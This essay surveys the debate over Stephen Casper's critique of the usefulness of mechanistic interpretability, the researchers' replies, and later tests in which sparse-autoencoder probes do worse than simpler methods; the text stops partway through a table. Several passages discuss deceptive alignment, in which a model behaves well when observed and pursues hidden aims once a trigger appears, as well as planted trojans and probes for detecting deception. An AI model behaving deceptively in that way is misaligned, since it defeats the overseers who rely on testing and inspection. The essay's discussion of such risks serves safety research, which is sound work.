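# How mechanistic interpretability researchers answered Stephen Casper's usefulness critique, and whether later results proved him right

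## What did Stephen Casper say was wrong with mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does a task well, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. The network ends up following a procedure that nobody wrote and that researchers can't simply read off the weights. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the researcher's job to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the binary file.

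Much of this research consists of looking for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim carry out an identifiable computation. In one image classifier, for example, researchers traced how some neurons detect edges in the pixels and later neurons combine those edges into curves.

Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour on test inputs, but a model could pass every test and still go wrong later. People who worry about AI safety hoped mechanistic interpretability would help catch such models. They most fear deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while it has other aims, and acts on those aims when some trigger appears. If the trigger never comes up in testing, the tests won't reveal the problem, but inspecting the model's internal computations might.

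Stephen Casper shared that hope. In a May 2023 interview for the AXRP podcast, he told Daniel Filan that interpretability was one of a small set of approaches that could characterise such hidden failures. He was then a PhD student at MIT who worked on interpretability and had co-written a survey of more than 300 papers on the inner workings of networks. He has since spent time at the UK AI Security Institute and is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. He remained part of the field after criticising it. He and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the people who answered him, are among the many co-authors of the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues).

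Casper made his case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS), a series of blog posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where AI safety researchers argue in public. He posted the first part on 9 February 2023 and the twelfth, which was meant to be the last, two weeks later. The series has since grown to fifteen parts.

### The engineering criterion

Casper proposed to "consider interpretations to be good to the extent that they are useful". Under his engineering criterion, an interpretability tool should do a useful task competitively with the other methods an engineer might use for it.

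Casper illustrated his point about competition with a parable. In 2015 a Google app labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix it. Alice, a brilliant interpretability researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. Another researcher then edits the model as her account suggests, and it starts to classify gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly solves the problem. Casper allows that Alice's work might prove useful later, but he argues that nobody should give her method extra credit for being difficult or interesting.

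On this view, interpretability has no special status for an engineer. Engineers can also learn about a network from test scores, inputs that fool it and its training data, so they should judge a circuit by how useful it is compared with those.

What would count as a useful task? Casper wanted benchmarks for how well a tool helps people, or automated processes, to do one of three things:

- predict how a network will behave on new kinds of input, for instance by finding inputs that make it fail
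- control what it does, by guiding edits to it
- replace it, or part of it, with a simpler program that does the same nontrivial job

Casper illustrates the difference from ordinary scientific testing with a "dog neuron". If a researcher generates an image that strongly excites a neuron, and the image looks like a dog, the researcher can hypothesize that the neuron detects dogs. Checking that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs tests this hypothesis, but only weakly, because a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Casper is satisfied only if deleting the neuron stops the network from classifying dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, without making it worse at anything else.

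Casper and some co-authors had just built a predictive benchmark. They used networks with twelve trojans, which are planted flaws that make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. They applied nine methods that generate images meant to reveal the triggers, and asked people to identify each trigger from a list of options. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. They did best with all nine methods together.

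Such tests were rare. Casper looked up the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, that had "interpretability" in the title. He found four and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a tiny sample, and none was about circuits. His case against mechanistic interpretability in particular is in part VI.

### Four complaints

In part VI, posted on 17 February 2023, Casper criticised the circuits-style research that Olah and his collaborators had begun in the late 2010s and that several AI safety organisations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, had taken up. He called this work valuable and said it had shaped his own thinking, but he made four complaints and said that at least one of them applied to every paper he had listed.

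Casper first criticised researchers for cherry-picking results. His main example was feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts a synthetic image until it excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues published a well-known set of these images in 2017, many of them striking. Casper, who often worked with the technique, said that typical images were much harder to make sense of. He also pointed out that Olah and colleagues had confirmed their reading of one neuron by looking at ordinary photographs from the dataset that excited it, and asked why they didn't just use the photographs.

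Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had already tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people reference images for one part of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would strongly excite the same part. People who saw synthetic reference images chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People did better with plain photographs, at 92%, and gave correct answers nearly four seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, a simple method to compare the synthetic images against.

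This is good evidence for part of what Casper said, and weaker evidence for the rest. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result. It does not show that cherry-picking had misled anyone. When Borowski and colleagues compared parts of the network that looked especially interpretable with parts chosen at random, people did only slightly better on the hand-picked ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is instead evidence about competitiveness, because a popular tool did worse than one that takes less effort. It also leaves open whether the two work well together. A reader of part VI objected that synthetic images can separate what activates a neuron from things that merely tend to appear alongside it. Casper agreed that this was a good reason to use both, but still thought that a test on a real task would have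 made a much stronger case than intuition did.

Casper illustrated his complaint about toy models and tasks with a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues. They examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, fills in the last word of sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. Their circuit finds all the names, removes any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains, here Mary. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the procedure outputs Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answers Charlie. The circuit therefore explains the model's behaviour only on a restricted family of sentences, not its wider ability to work out who receives what.

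Casper thought that tasks like this gave researchers an unfair advantage. The hard part of explaining a network is coming up with the right hypothesis about its mechanism, and if the task has a simple solution, a person can do that before looking inside. The curve detectors, for instance, build curves from edges, as one would expect. But engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program, and Casper expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are similarly hard to guess. Success on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the methods will work on hard ones. He added that researchers did not explain in their papers why they had picked these tasks, so readers could suspect them of reporting only the ones that happened to work. In part VII he challenged the field with tasks he chose himself.

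Even where the method works, it takes a lot of expert labour. Casper objected that people were generating the hypotheses by hand, which would take an impossible amount of work for large networks. Induction heads, for example, are components of language models that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues studied them directly in small models in 2022, but relied mostly on correlations and analogy for large ones. Casper concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritise. That seems too strong, because, as one reader replied, people can keep contributing as long as the human labour grows much more slowly than the network.

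Casper's remaining complaint was that the field had failed to produce competitive tools. He listed tasks that researchers might do with a good understanding of a network, such as removing the neurons behind a bias, finding a planted trojan, or labelling the kinds of input on which a network tends to fail. He asked readers how impressed they would be if mechanistic researchers did these by studying circuits, then pointed out that people using other methods had already done them all.

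Casper again used Wang and colleagues as his example, and he thought they had come closest to doing something useful. When they disabled their circuit, the model got worse at the task, but some of its performance remained unexplained. Casper also warned that researchers who isolate a subnetwork that does a task may have compressed the network without discovering how it normally works. Earlier research had shown that one can "train" a network just by deleting weights until what is left performs a task.

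### Exploration and verification

Casper was careful not to dismiss basic science. He expected people to reply that we first need to find out what is going on inside these systems, and he enthusiastically agreed. Engineers explore, build toy models and try out new concepts all the time. But he believed exploratory work took up most of the field's effort, and he thought it shouldn't. He also asked researchers to label exploratory work as exploratory and to be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. If that depended on further work nobody was doing, he suggested that perhaps someone should do it.

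He gave Filan his reasons for wanting to shift the balance. If very capable AI may arrive soon, basic research has less time to produce useful results. Practical tasks also show more clearly whether the field is making progress, and this reason holds even if AI is expected to develop slowly. Casper thought the promises people were making for basic interpretability research in 2023 sounded very much like those of 2017, with no remarkable progress in between. He admitted that this was a very general claim. It is also compatible with the view that six years is too short.

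Casper also expected people to reply that we need mechanistic interpretability for verification, to show that a model will always or never do a certain thing. He was doubtful. Other researchers had spent years on methods for giving formal guarantees about neural networks, and those methods had not become standard engineering tools. Tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can also make a network behave in unexpected ways. An explanation that covers ordinary inputs does not rule out such behavior.

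The problem of deceptive AI attracted many safety researchers to mechanistic interpretability. Casper accepted that mechanistic tools might help with it, but denied that they were the only option. He pointed to latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and trains it to behave well anyway. He also argued that AI could do great harm in many ways that involve no deception.

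### The five tiers of 2024

Casper's tone had sharpened by May 2024. In *EIS XIII*, a response to new research from Anthropic, he wondered whether the company's interpretability team was doing practical safety work or "safety washing", meaning work that serves to make a company look responsible. In part XIV, that October, he was more hopeful, and set out five tiers of rigour for interpretability research that aims at safety:

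1. Pontification. Researchers look at their results and assert what they mean.
2. Basic science. They use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
3. Toy demonstrations. They do a useful type of task, but in a simplified, hand-picked or unusually convenient setting.
4. Useful engineering. They do a useful task in a way that is unique or convincingly better than other machine learning techniques.
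5. Net safety benefit. The tool is useful in practice and also does more to reduce risks than to make AI more capable.

Casper put several recent results high in the third tier. He gave the most praise to Marks and colleagues (2024), who found and reduced a gender bias in a small language model. The bias was already known, which made this a toy task. But their method did not need labelled examples that separated gender from the property the model was supposed to detect. Casper liked this because people debugging real systems often don't know exactly what they are looking for.

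He thought one result had just about reached the fourth tier. Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and extracted concepts from its internal computations that mattered for its play. They then taught these concepts to expert chess players, who learned something useful from them. Casper called it possibly the most impressive interpretability research to date. It fits his own criterion slightly awkwardly, because his case for it rested on a judgement that the same thing may have been hard to achieve in any other way, rather than on a measured win over another method.

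As far as Casper knew, nothing had reached the fifth tier, which is stricter than the engineering criterion. A tool could beat every baseline and still fall short of it if companies used the tool mainly to build more powerful systems. Casper guessed that mechanistic tools would favour safety, since he expected them to be better at removing abilities from a model than at adding them. But he had little confidence that the leading AI companies would use them only for good purposes, and he wondered whether he should have spent less time worrying that interpretability would fail and more time thinking about what would happen if it succeeded.

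## How did interpretability researchers answer him in 2023 and 2024?

Casper discussed his critique with some of its targets before publishing it. Neel Nanda and Chris Olah both commented on part VI, and Nanda corrected Casper's misreading of Olsson and colleagues on induction heads. In part VII, Casper set the field a challenge that used some of Nanda's code, and Nanda contributed part of the prize.

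### Two puzzles

Casper had complained that researchers picked tasks whose solutions they could guess. For the challenge, he made up two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, and kept the rules secret. Readers had to recover each rule by studying the network and give evidence for how it worked. He and Nanda offered to donate $1,500 to charity if someone solved both. Casper called the puzzles toys, but he thought an approach that failed on them would be unlikely to do much for the safety of advanced systems.

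The first network sorted images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes. Even small networks trained on MNIST can be hard to understand. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it tried to explain some of these networks, found this harder than expected, and moved on to language models.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, described how they reverse-engineered Casper's network. They began with the 200-neuron layer just before the output. When they plotted its activations for many images in two dimensions, the points formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. They then generated an image to excite each neuron and noticed two main types, one responding to the shape of a handwritten 1 and the other to its negative,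 with light and dark swapped. The one image Casper had supplied as a hint, a 1, lay at the far end of one arm of the V, and its negative lay along the other arm.

The network measured how much each image resembled this particular 1. It put very similar and very dissimilar images in one class and everything in between in the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version of the rule matched the network's classification on 96.2% of images. Casper had instead used the total pixel-by-pixel difference from the hint image, which ranks images in nearly the same way because most pixels in such an image are close to black or white.

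Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activation on one image with its activation on another image that the explanation treats the same way. If the explanation is right, the network's behavior should not change. They claimed that 48 neurons detected the 1, 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing useful. When they made all the replacements this account allowed at once, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

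Casper called Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution a clear win for the field in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. One of the two tools they found most useful was feature visualisation, which he had criticised in part VI. But Casper also reported that another person had used the hint to find the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside it. Casper regretted giving the hint and was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. Still, the result is awkward by the engineering criterion, because a much simpler method also recovered the rule.

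Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had less success with the second puzzle, where they worked out the network's mechanism but not Casper's labeling rule. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it labeled each pair of whole numbers 0 or 1. Casper's rule combined several conditions, some of which drew curved boundaries between the labels and one of which produced a repeating pattern. The network did almost all of its computation in its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each input. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network, because the network had never learned it.

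Casper found this convincing and declared the puzzle solved, with a caveat. The network seemed to label a new pair by interpolating from nearby pairs in its training data. He still wanted to know why it made mistakes only near the curved boundaries, and how it had learned the repeating part so well.

More broadly, Casper expected little progress from attempts to understand realistic models thoroughly. Researchers who hope to reverse-engineer networks tend to assume that the networks contain something like a program, but there may be no such program if networks mostly interpolate. One small transformer trained on an arbitrary rule is weak evidence for this, though he also pointed to theoretical work and to the field's general difficulties. And his other network had learned a neat procedure, even though he had not selected it for being easy to interpret.

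Casper admitted that both puzzles were solved sooner and better than he expected. He wanted future challenges to stop using toy problems. A reader objected that toy problems take few resources, are open to more people, and are good for testing ideas that aren't yet ready for large models.

### The case for basic science

Casper had already had this argument in February 2023, when a commenter on part V of his sequence wrote that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that help with real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms deeply can pay off in ways that are hard to predict.

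Casper didn't dispute the history, but he answered that the toy problems in this field were a different, easier kind of problem than the real ones. He also said that toy work must eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction.

The argument resumed in August 2023, when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk and rejected nearly all of them. He claimed, much as Casper had, that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it.

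Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, strongly disagreed with this way of judging research. He asked readers to imagine someone listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought interpretability was the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and that this was reason enough to do it. But he agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

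Segerie replied that one could defend any research direction with the same argument. I think he was right, at least about the analogy.

 Electricity and astronomy come to mind because they paid off, and nobody remembers the lines of research that didn't.

Another commenter suggested that people who want a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on mathematical theories of it, and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that such theories could connect networks to the real world they learn about. He also said that interpretability researchers had found fundamental phenomena as well as individual circuits. One of his examples was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

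Casper joined in and accused Ngo of something like a motte and bailey, retreating to an easily defended claim when someone attacks a bolder one. He agreed that it would be great to understand neural networks better, but wrote that most of the leading research didn't seem to be achieving this in a way that would help safety any time soon. Ngo answered that much of Segerie's post took the form "I don't see how" interpretability could do something, and that nobody will see how until someone invents the technique. Casper found this reasonable and hoped it would work out, but he worried that people had been saying similar things for more than seven years without successes to match the effort.

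He also guessed that Ngo would have expected this slow record, so it probably wasn't why they disagreed. If basic research leads to applications late and unpredictably, a few years without any are only weak evidence against it. But then its defenders need to say what would count as evidence, and Ngo's examples don't help with that.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered more practically that he saw his colleagues' interpretability work mainly as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could use. In debate, for example, where AI systems criticise each other's arguments, they might one day also criticise each other's internal reasoning. Shah didn't usually try to explain how the work being done at the time would lead to such uses, because he thought it was too hard to predict what researchers would be able to build after several more years.

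But Shah was becoming less excited about analysing circuits for simple algorithmic tasks by hand, and more interested in downstream tasks, which can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as fixing a fault in a model. He didn't necessarily expect interpretability to beat the alternatives on these tasks yet. He liked them because researchers who don't really understand what is going on will fail at them. This gives basic scientists a reason to accept much of what Casper wanted, even if they reject his view that usefulness is what makes an interpretation good. Shah acknowledged that some colleagues disagreed with him and thought that chasing applications would distract from basic obstacles such as superposition.

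More than a year later, Segerie reviewed *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and wrote that he had been dismissing the genuine value of understanding how models work. He had also become more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, matches one concept a person can understand. But Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that did better than more conventional methods on a realistic task.

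### How much does an explanation have to explain?

Nanda set out his position in a long written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, December 2023). Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research took the sceptical side, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated.

Nanda began by basically agreeing with Casper's main factual claim, that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, though he hesitated to call it very far from useful. He argued for continuing because models seem to have real structure that people can understand. Researchers had found things like induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text, when they could have found only a mess. He also thought that explaining an important part of what a model does, or the gist of it, might be enough.

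Shlegeris wasn't sure that researchers had found even these. He claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means components that are well explained by saying they do induction. The disagreement centered on a way of scoring explanations. Researchers first replace a component's output with its average, which makes the model worse at predicting text. Then they replace the component with a simple program that does what their explanation claims, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. For induction heads, Shlegeris and Greenblatt estimated that roughly 10–20% returns. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating certain earlier words. His students could recover 77% with a loose version of their explanation and 30–40% with a more specific one.

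It is unclear whether 77% is good because, as Shlegeris pointed out, GPT-2 small, a weak early model, already gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this sort of measure. Researchers could therefore explain a large share of GPT-4's performance without explaining what makes it smarter than its predecessors. He expected the dangerous abilities of future models to lie in what makes them smarter than earlier ones. Greenblatt roughly calculated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5, and he thought researchers might need about 99%.

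Nanda called this a compelling point. He replied that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, so an overall percentage could mislead. He also thought that replacing one component disturbs the rest of the model, which can make a good explanation look worse than it is. But he said he would be notably less optimistic if the field really needed 99%.

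How much an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. If the aim is to prove that a model isn't deceiving anyone, the unexplained part matters a great deal, because the deception could be there. Greenblatt doubted that mechanistic interpretability could provide strong evidence against deceptive alignment even with much better tools, and Nanda was also fairly pessimistic about ruling out deception by listing everything in a model. A tool for a narrower job may need to explain far less than 99%. Nanda asked what the others would think if a mediocre explanation, covering perhaps 20–60%, led someone to a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. Greenblatt said he would be excited, but that the credit would belong to the practical result, which researchers would have to compare seriously with other methods.

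This is very close to the engineering criterion, but the sceptics were more patient than that criterion might suggest. Greenblatt supported what he called industrial policy for the field, meaning it could make sense to fund the work before it was competitive. Shlegeris didn't demand that every project have a detailed plan for reducing risk. He was concerned about projects that had neither a way to ground the work empirically, most easily by getting steadily better at some useful task, nor a clear argument that the work would eventually be useful.

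Habryka suggested that you would learn something if you asked a model an innocent question and saw all of its neurons for murder and deception become active. Greenblatt answered that it would be more effective to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first. He was curious whether an SAE would contain a latent for deception, and said he would trust such a latent somewhat more than a probe, though he expected it to be harder to find and less reliable.

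In the comments, Sam Marks, who later led the study of gender bias that Casper praised, described a case in which a probe might not be enough to tell whether a model believes a statement. The model may represent both "this is true" and "humans believe this", and the two may match in every example people can label. A probe trained on those examples could learn either one. If researchers could find the separate latents and see how the model computes them, they might be able to tell which one represents truth, for instance by noticing that the other depends on reasoning about people.

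Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable hope but doubted the results would be so clear. He said researchers might find thousands of latents that all look a bit like truth, with no way to tell which one represents it. He also asked why they couldn't train several probes and examine how the model computes what each one detects. Marks hadn't considered that option and said it would be very exciting if it worked.

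Nanda was already looking for practical projects for the junior researchers he supervised. He wanted them to study why models make things up, why they refuse requests, and why a particular jailbreak works. Shlegeris said he would be shocked and very impressed if any of these projects succeeded by his own standards. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues, including Nanda, showed that they could control whether a model refuses by changing its activations along a single direction. Casper counted this among the better toy demonstrations. Other researchers used the finding to make models more robust to attack, but their method did not outperform latent adversarial training, which Casper had recommended in 2023.

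### Predicting the next paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic might do in its next paper on SAEs and gave each a probability. Later that month, Anthropic published its results from applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Casper judged that the researchers had done three of the ten, including a proof of concept for a useful type of task. They had not done a harder version, which was to find and remove a harmful behaviour competitively with other methods.

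He had given probabilities to ten things that Anthropic might do in the paper. He scored the paper by taking the number of those things that Anthropic did and subtracting the sum of the ten probabilities. Anthropic did three, and the probabilities added up to 3.74, so the score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

A negative score means that Anthropic did less than Casper had expected on average. But the gap is less than one item out of ten, and the three things Anthropic did were the three he had thought more likely than not. The score is therefore weak evidence for his suspicion of safety washing. His better argument was that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs beat other methods at anything practical.

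Several readers defended Anthropic. One argued that scaling was itself an important result because nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. Outside researchers could test the method's robustness, this reader said, but only a company like Anthropic could run the scaling experiment.

Another reader objected to Casper's complaint about a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes. The reader said the falsehood was the firm's, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought that broad statements in the paper, such as that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", had helped spread the misconception.

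A third reader asked why steering didn't count as a practical task. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Anthropic had found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model mention the bridge in almost everything it wrote. Casper accepted this as a proof of concept, but Anthropic had picked the demonstration after seeing which latents it had. He wanted researchers to choose the changes first, try to make them with SAEs, and compare the results with the many other ways of editing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because SAEs must first be trained, which takes a lot of computing power.

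Casper made eight new predictions in October 2024, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each required SAEs to compete with the relevant baselines in a fair test. His probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected the paper to include between one and two of them on average.

Shah told him this was far too high for a paper from DeepMind. If his team got good results on any one item, they would probably publish that alone. They might also write about something that wasn't on the list, or report negative results, as they did the following March. Shah advised Casper to predict what would happen by a certain date instead, because what goes into "the next paper" depends on how a team happens to divide up its work. Casper defended his numbers but conceded part of the point, and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did just one thing really well.

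Nanda had meanwhile opened a public forecasting market on whether anyone would, within a year, use SAEs or a similar technique on a downstream task and beat the baselines. Casper thought Nanda's rules captured exactly what would count as an impressive advance, and inferred that Nanda and his collaborators were already working on it. The market's forecast was 63%, which Casper found surprisingly low, and he said he would definitely bet on success.

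## What happened when the tools were tested against simpler methods?

By the time Nanda opened his forecasting market, SAEs had become the field's main tool, so most of the tests that followed were tests of SAEs. An SAE works on the activations at one point in a model, which form a list of numbers, x. It processes them in three steps:

1. It encodes them. For each latent, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant, which gives Wx + b.
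2. It switches most latents off. A function f sets low values to zero, so that only a few latents stay active. The result is z = f(Wx + b).
3. It reconstructs the activations. Each latent has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The SAE multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds them all up, with another constant, to get an approximation x̂.

Training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total value of the active latents. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active latents directly. The dictionary is much larger than the list of numbers it describes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers.

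None of this requires labelled examples. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent seems to mean, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it most. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the activations, but it learns from labelled examples, so researchers must know in advance what they are looking for.

### Google DeepMind's test

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against the concepts a model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, therefore looked for a downstream task. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some previously difficult task possible. A downstream task would also let the team compare SAEs with other methods an engineer might use. The team would have been encouraged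 even if SAEs had only come close to the baseline, provided they worked in a clearly different way.

Smith's team published the results in March 2025. The task was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. They chose it partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training data. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including ones that separate the training examples only by accident. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents, each standing for a clear concept such as danger or violence, should be less able to rely on accidental patterns, so the team predicted that it would generalise better.

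They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for out-of-distribution testing. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into innocent requests, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

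The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and about 0.999 out of distribution.

Single latents generally did much worse. Probes that combined several latents came closer, though Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about how many were needed. Their summary gives about 20 to fit the training data, but in their detailed results five or more closed most of the gap. These probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction.

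The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on the wrong data, which included no conversations produced by the model itself. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations. Performance barely fell on the training data, but the out-of-distribution AUROC fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. The SAEs were evidently discarding some of the information that generalises.

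SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison. That makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe would presumably have learned these differences and generalised worse if they had stayed in the data. The team thought it might have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

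The prediction may have failed because the SAEs missed the relevant concepts, or because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. A dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not particularly favor the real ones. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true. They called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to change direction, and they changed direction only in light of other negative results.

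### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, by then at Anthropic, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not have beaten the simpler methods. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He was glad to have the result, but saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task.

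In defending SAEs, Marks said he thought that when an ordinary baseline beats an SAE, people should usually conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they had thought. He counted linear probes as ordinary baselines if researchers use them only to classify and don't study the direction the probe has found.

Nanda replied that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind. Other downstream tests had failed too, SAEs turned out to have many technical flaws, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them. He would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than the probe, but he thought a large gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, accepted Marks's broader conclusion and said he had become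 more pessimistic about interpretability in general.

Marks seems right that the experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Smith and colleagues had themselves written that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. A reader suggested a better test, predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, since the model's concept of harm may differ from that of the people who labelled the data. SAEs still fail the engineering criterion, though, because the probe is the better tool for detecting harmful prompts.

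Marks believed interpretability would be most useful where people can't collect data that isolate what they are worried about. His example was his own gender-bias study, which Casper had praised for needing no such data. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be unavailable in practice if people put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. Marks's example had also become less impressive, because someone had found that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task. Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident his method would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

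### More tests of probing and steering

One classification task could easily be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), with Nanda as senior author, used 113, ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They tested whether this person would do better with SAE probes among the options.

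With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Having the extra option would slightly lower average performance, because the method that looks best in validation isn't always best on new data. The researchers then tried conditions where they thought SAEs might help: as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, and wrong labels on up to half the examples. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these. On eight datasets with out-of-distribution test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than an ordinary probe.

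In one failure, a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description was reasonable for the English examples but misleading about what the latent would do elsewhere, as with Casper's imagined dog neuron.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report from Anthropic that SAE probes slightly beat baselines when they use a whole prompt and not just its last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). When they let SAE probes use the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a sensible way to use the whole prompt too. An SAE latent also led them to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as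 grammatical, but an ordinary probe found such sentences too.

The main comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tests how well each method can make a model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. *AxBench* also measures how well each method detects a concept in a text.

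| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
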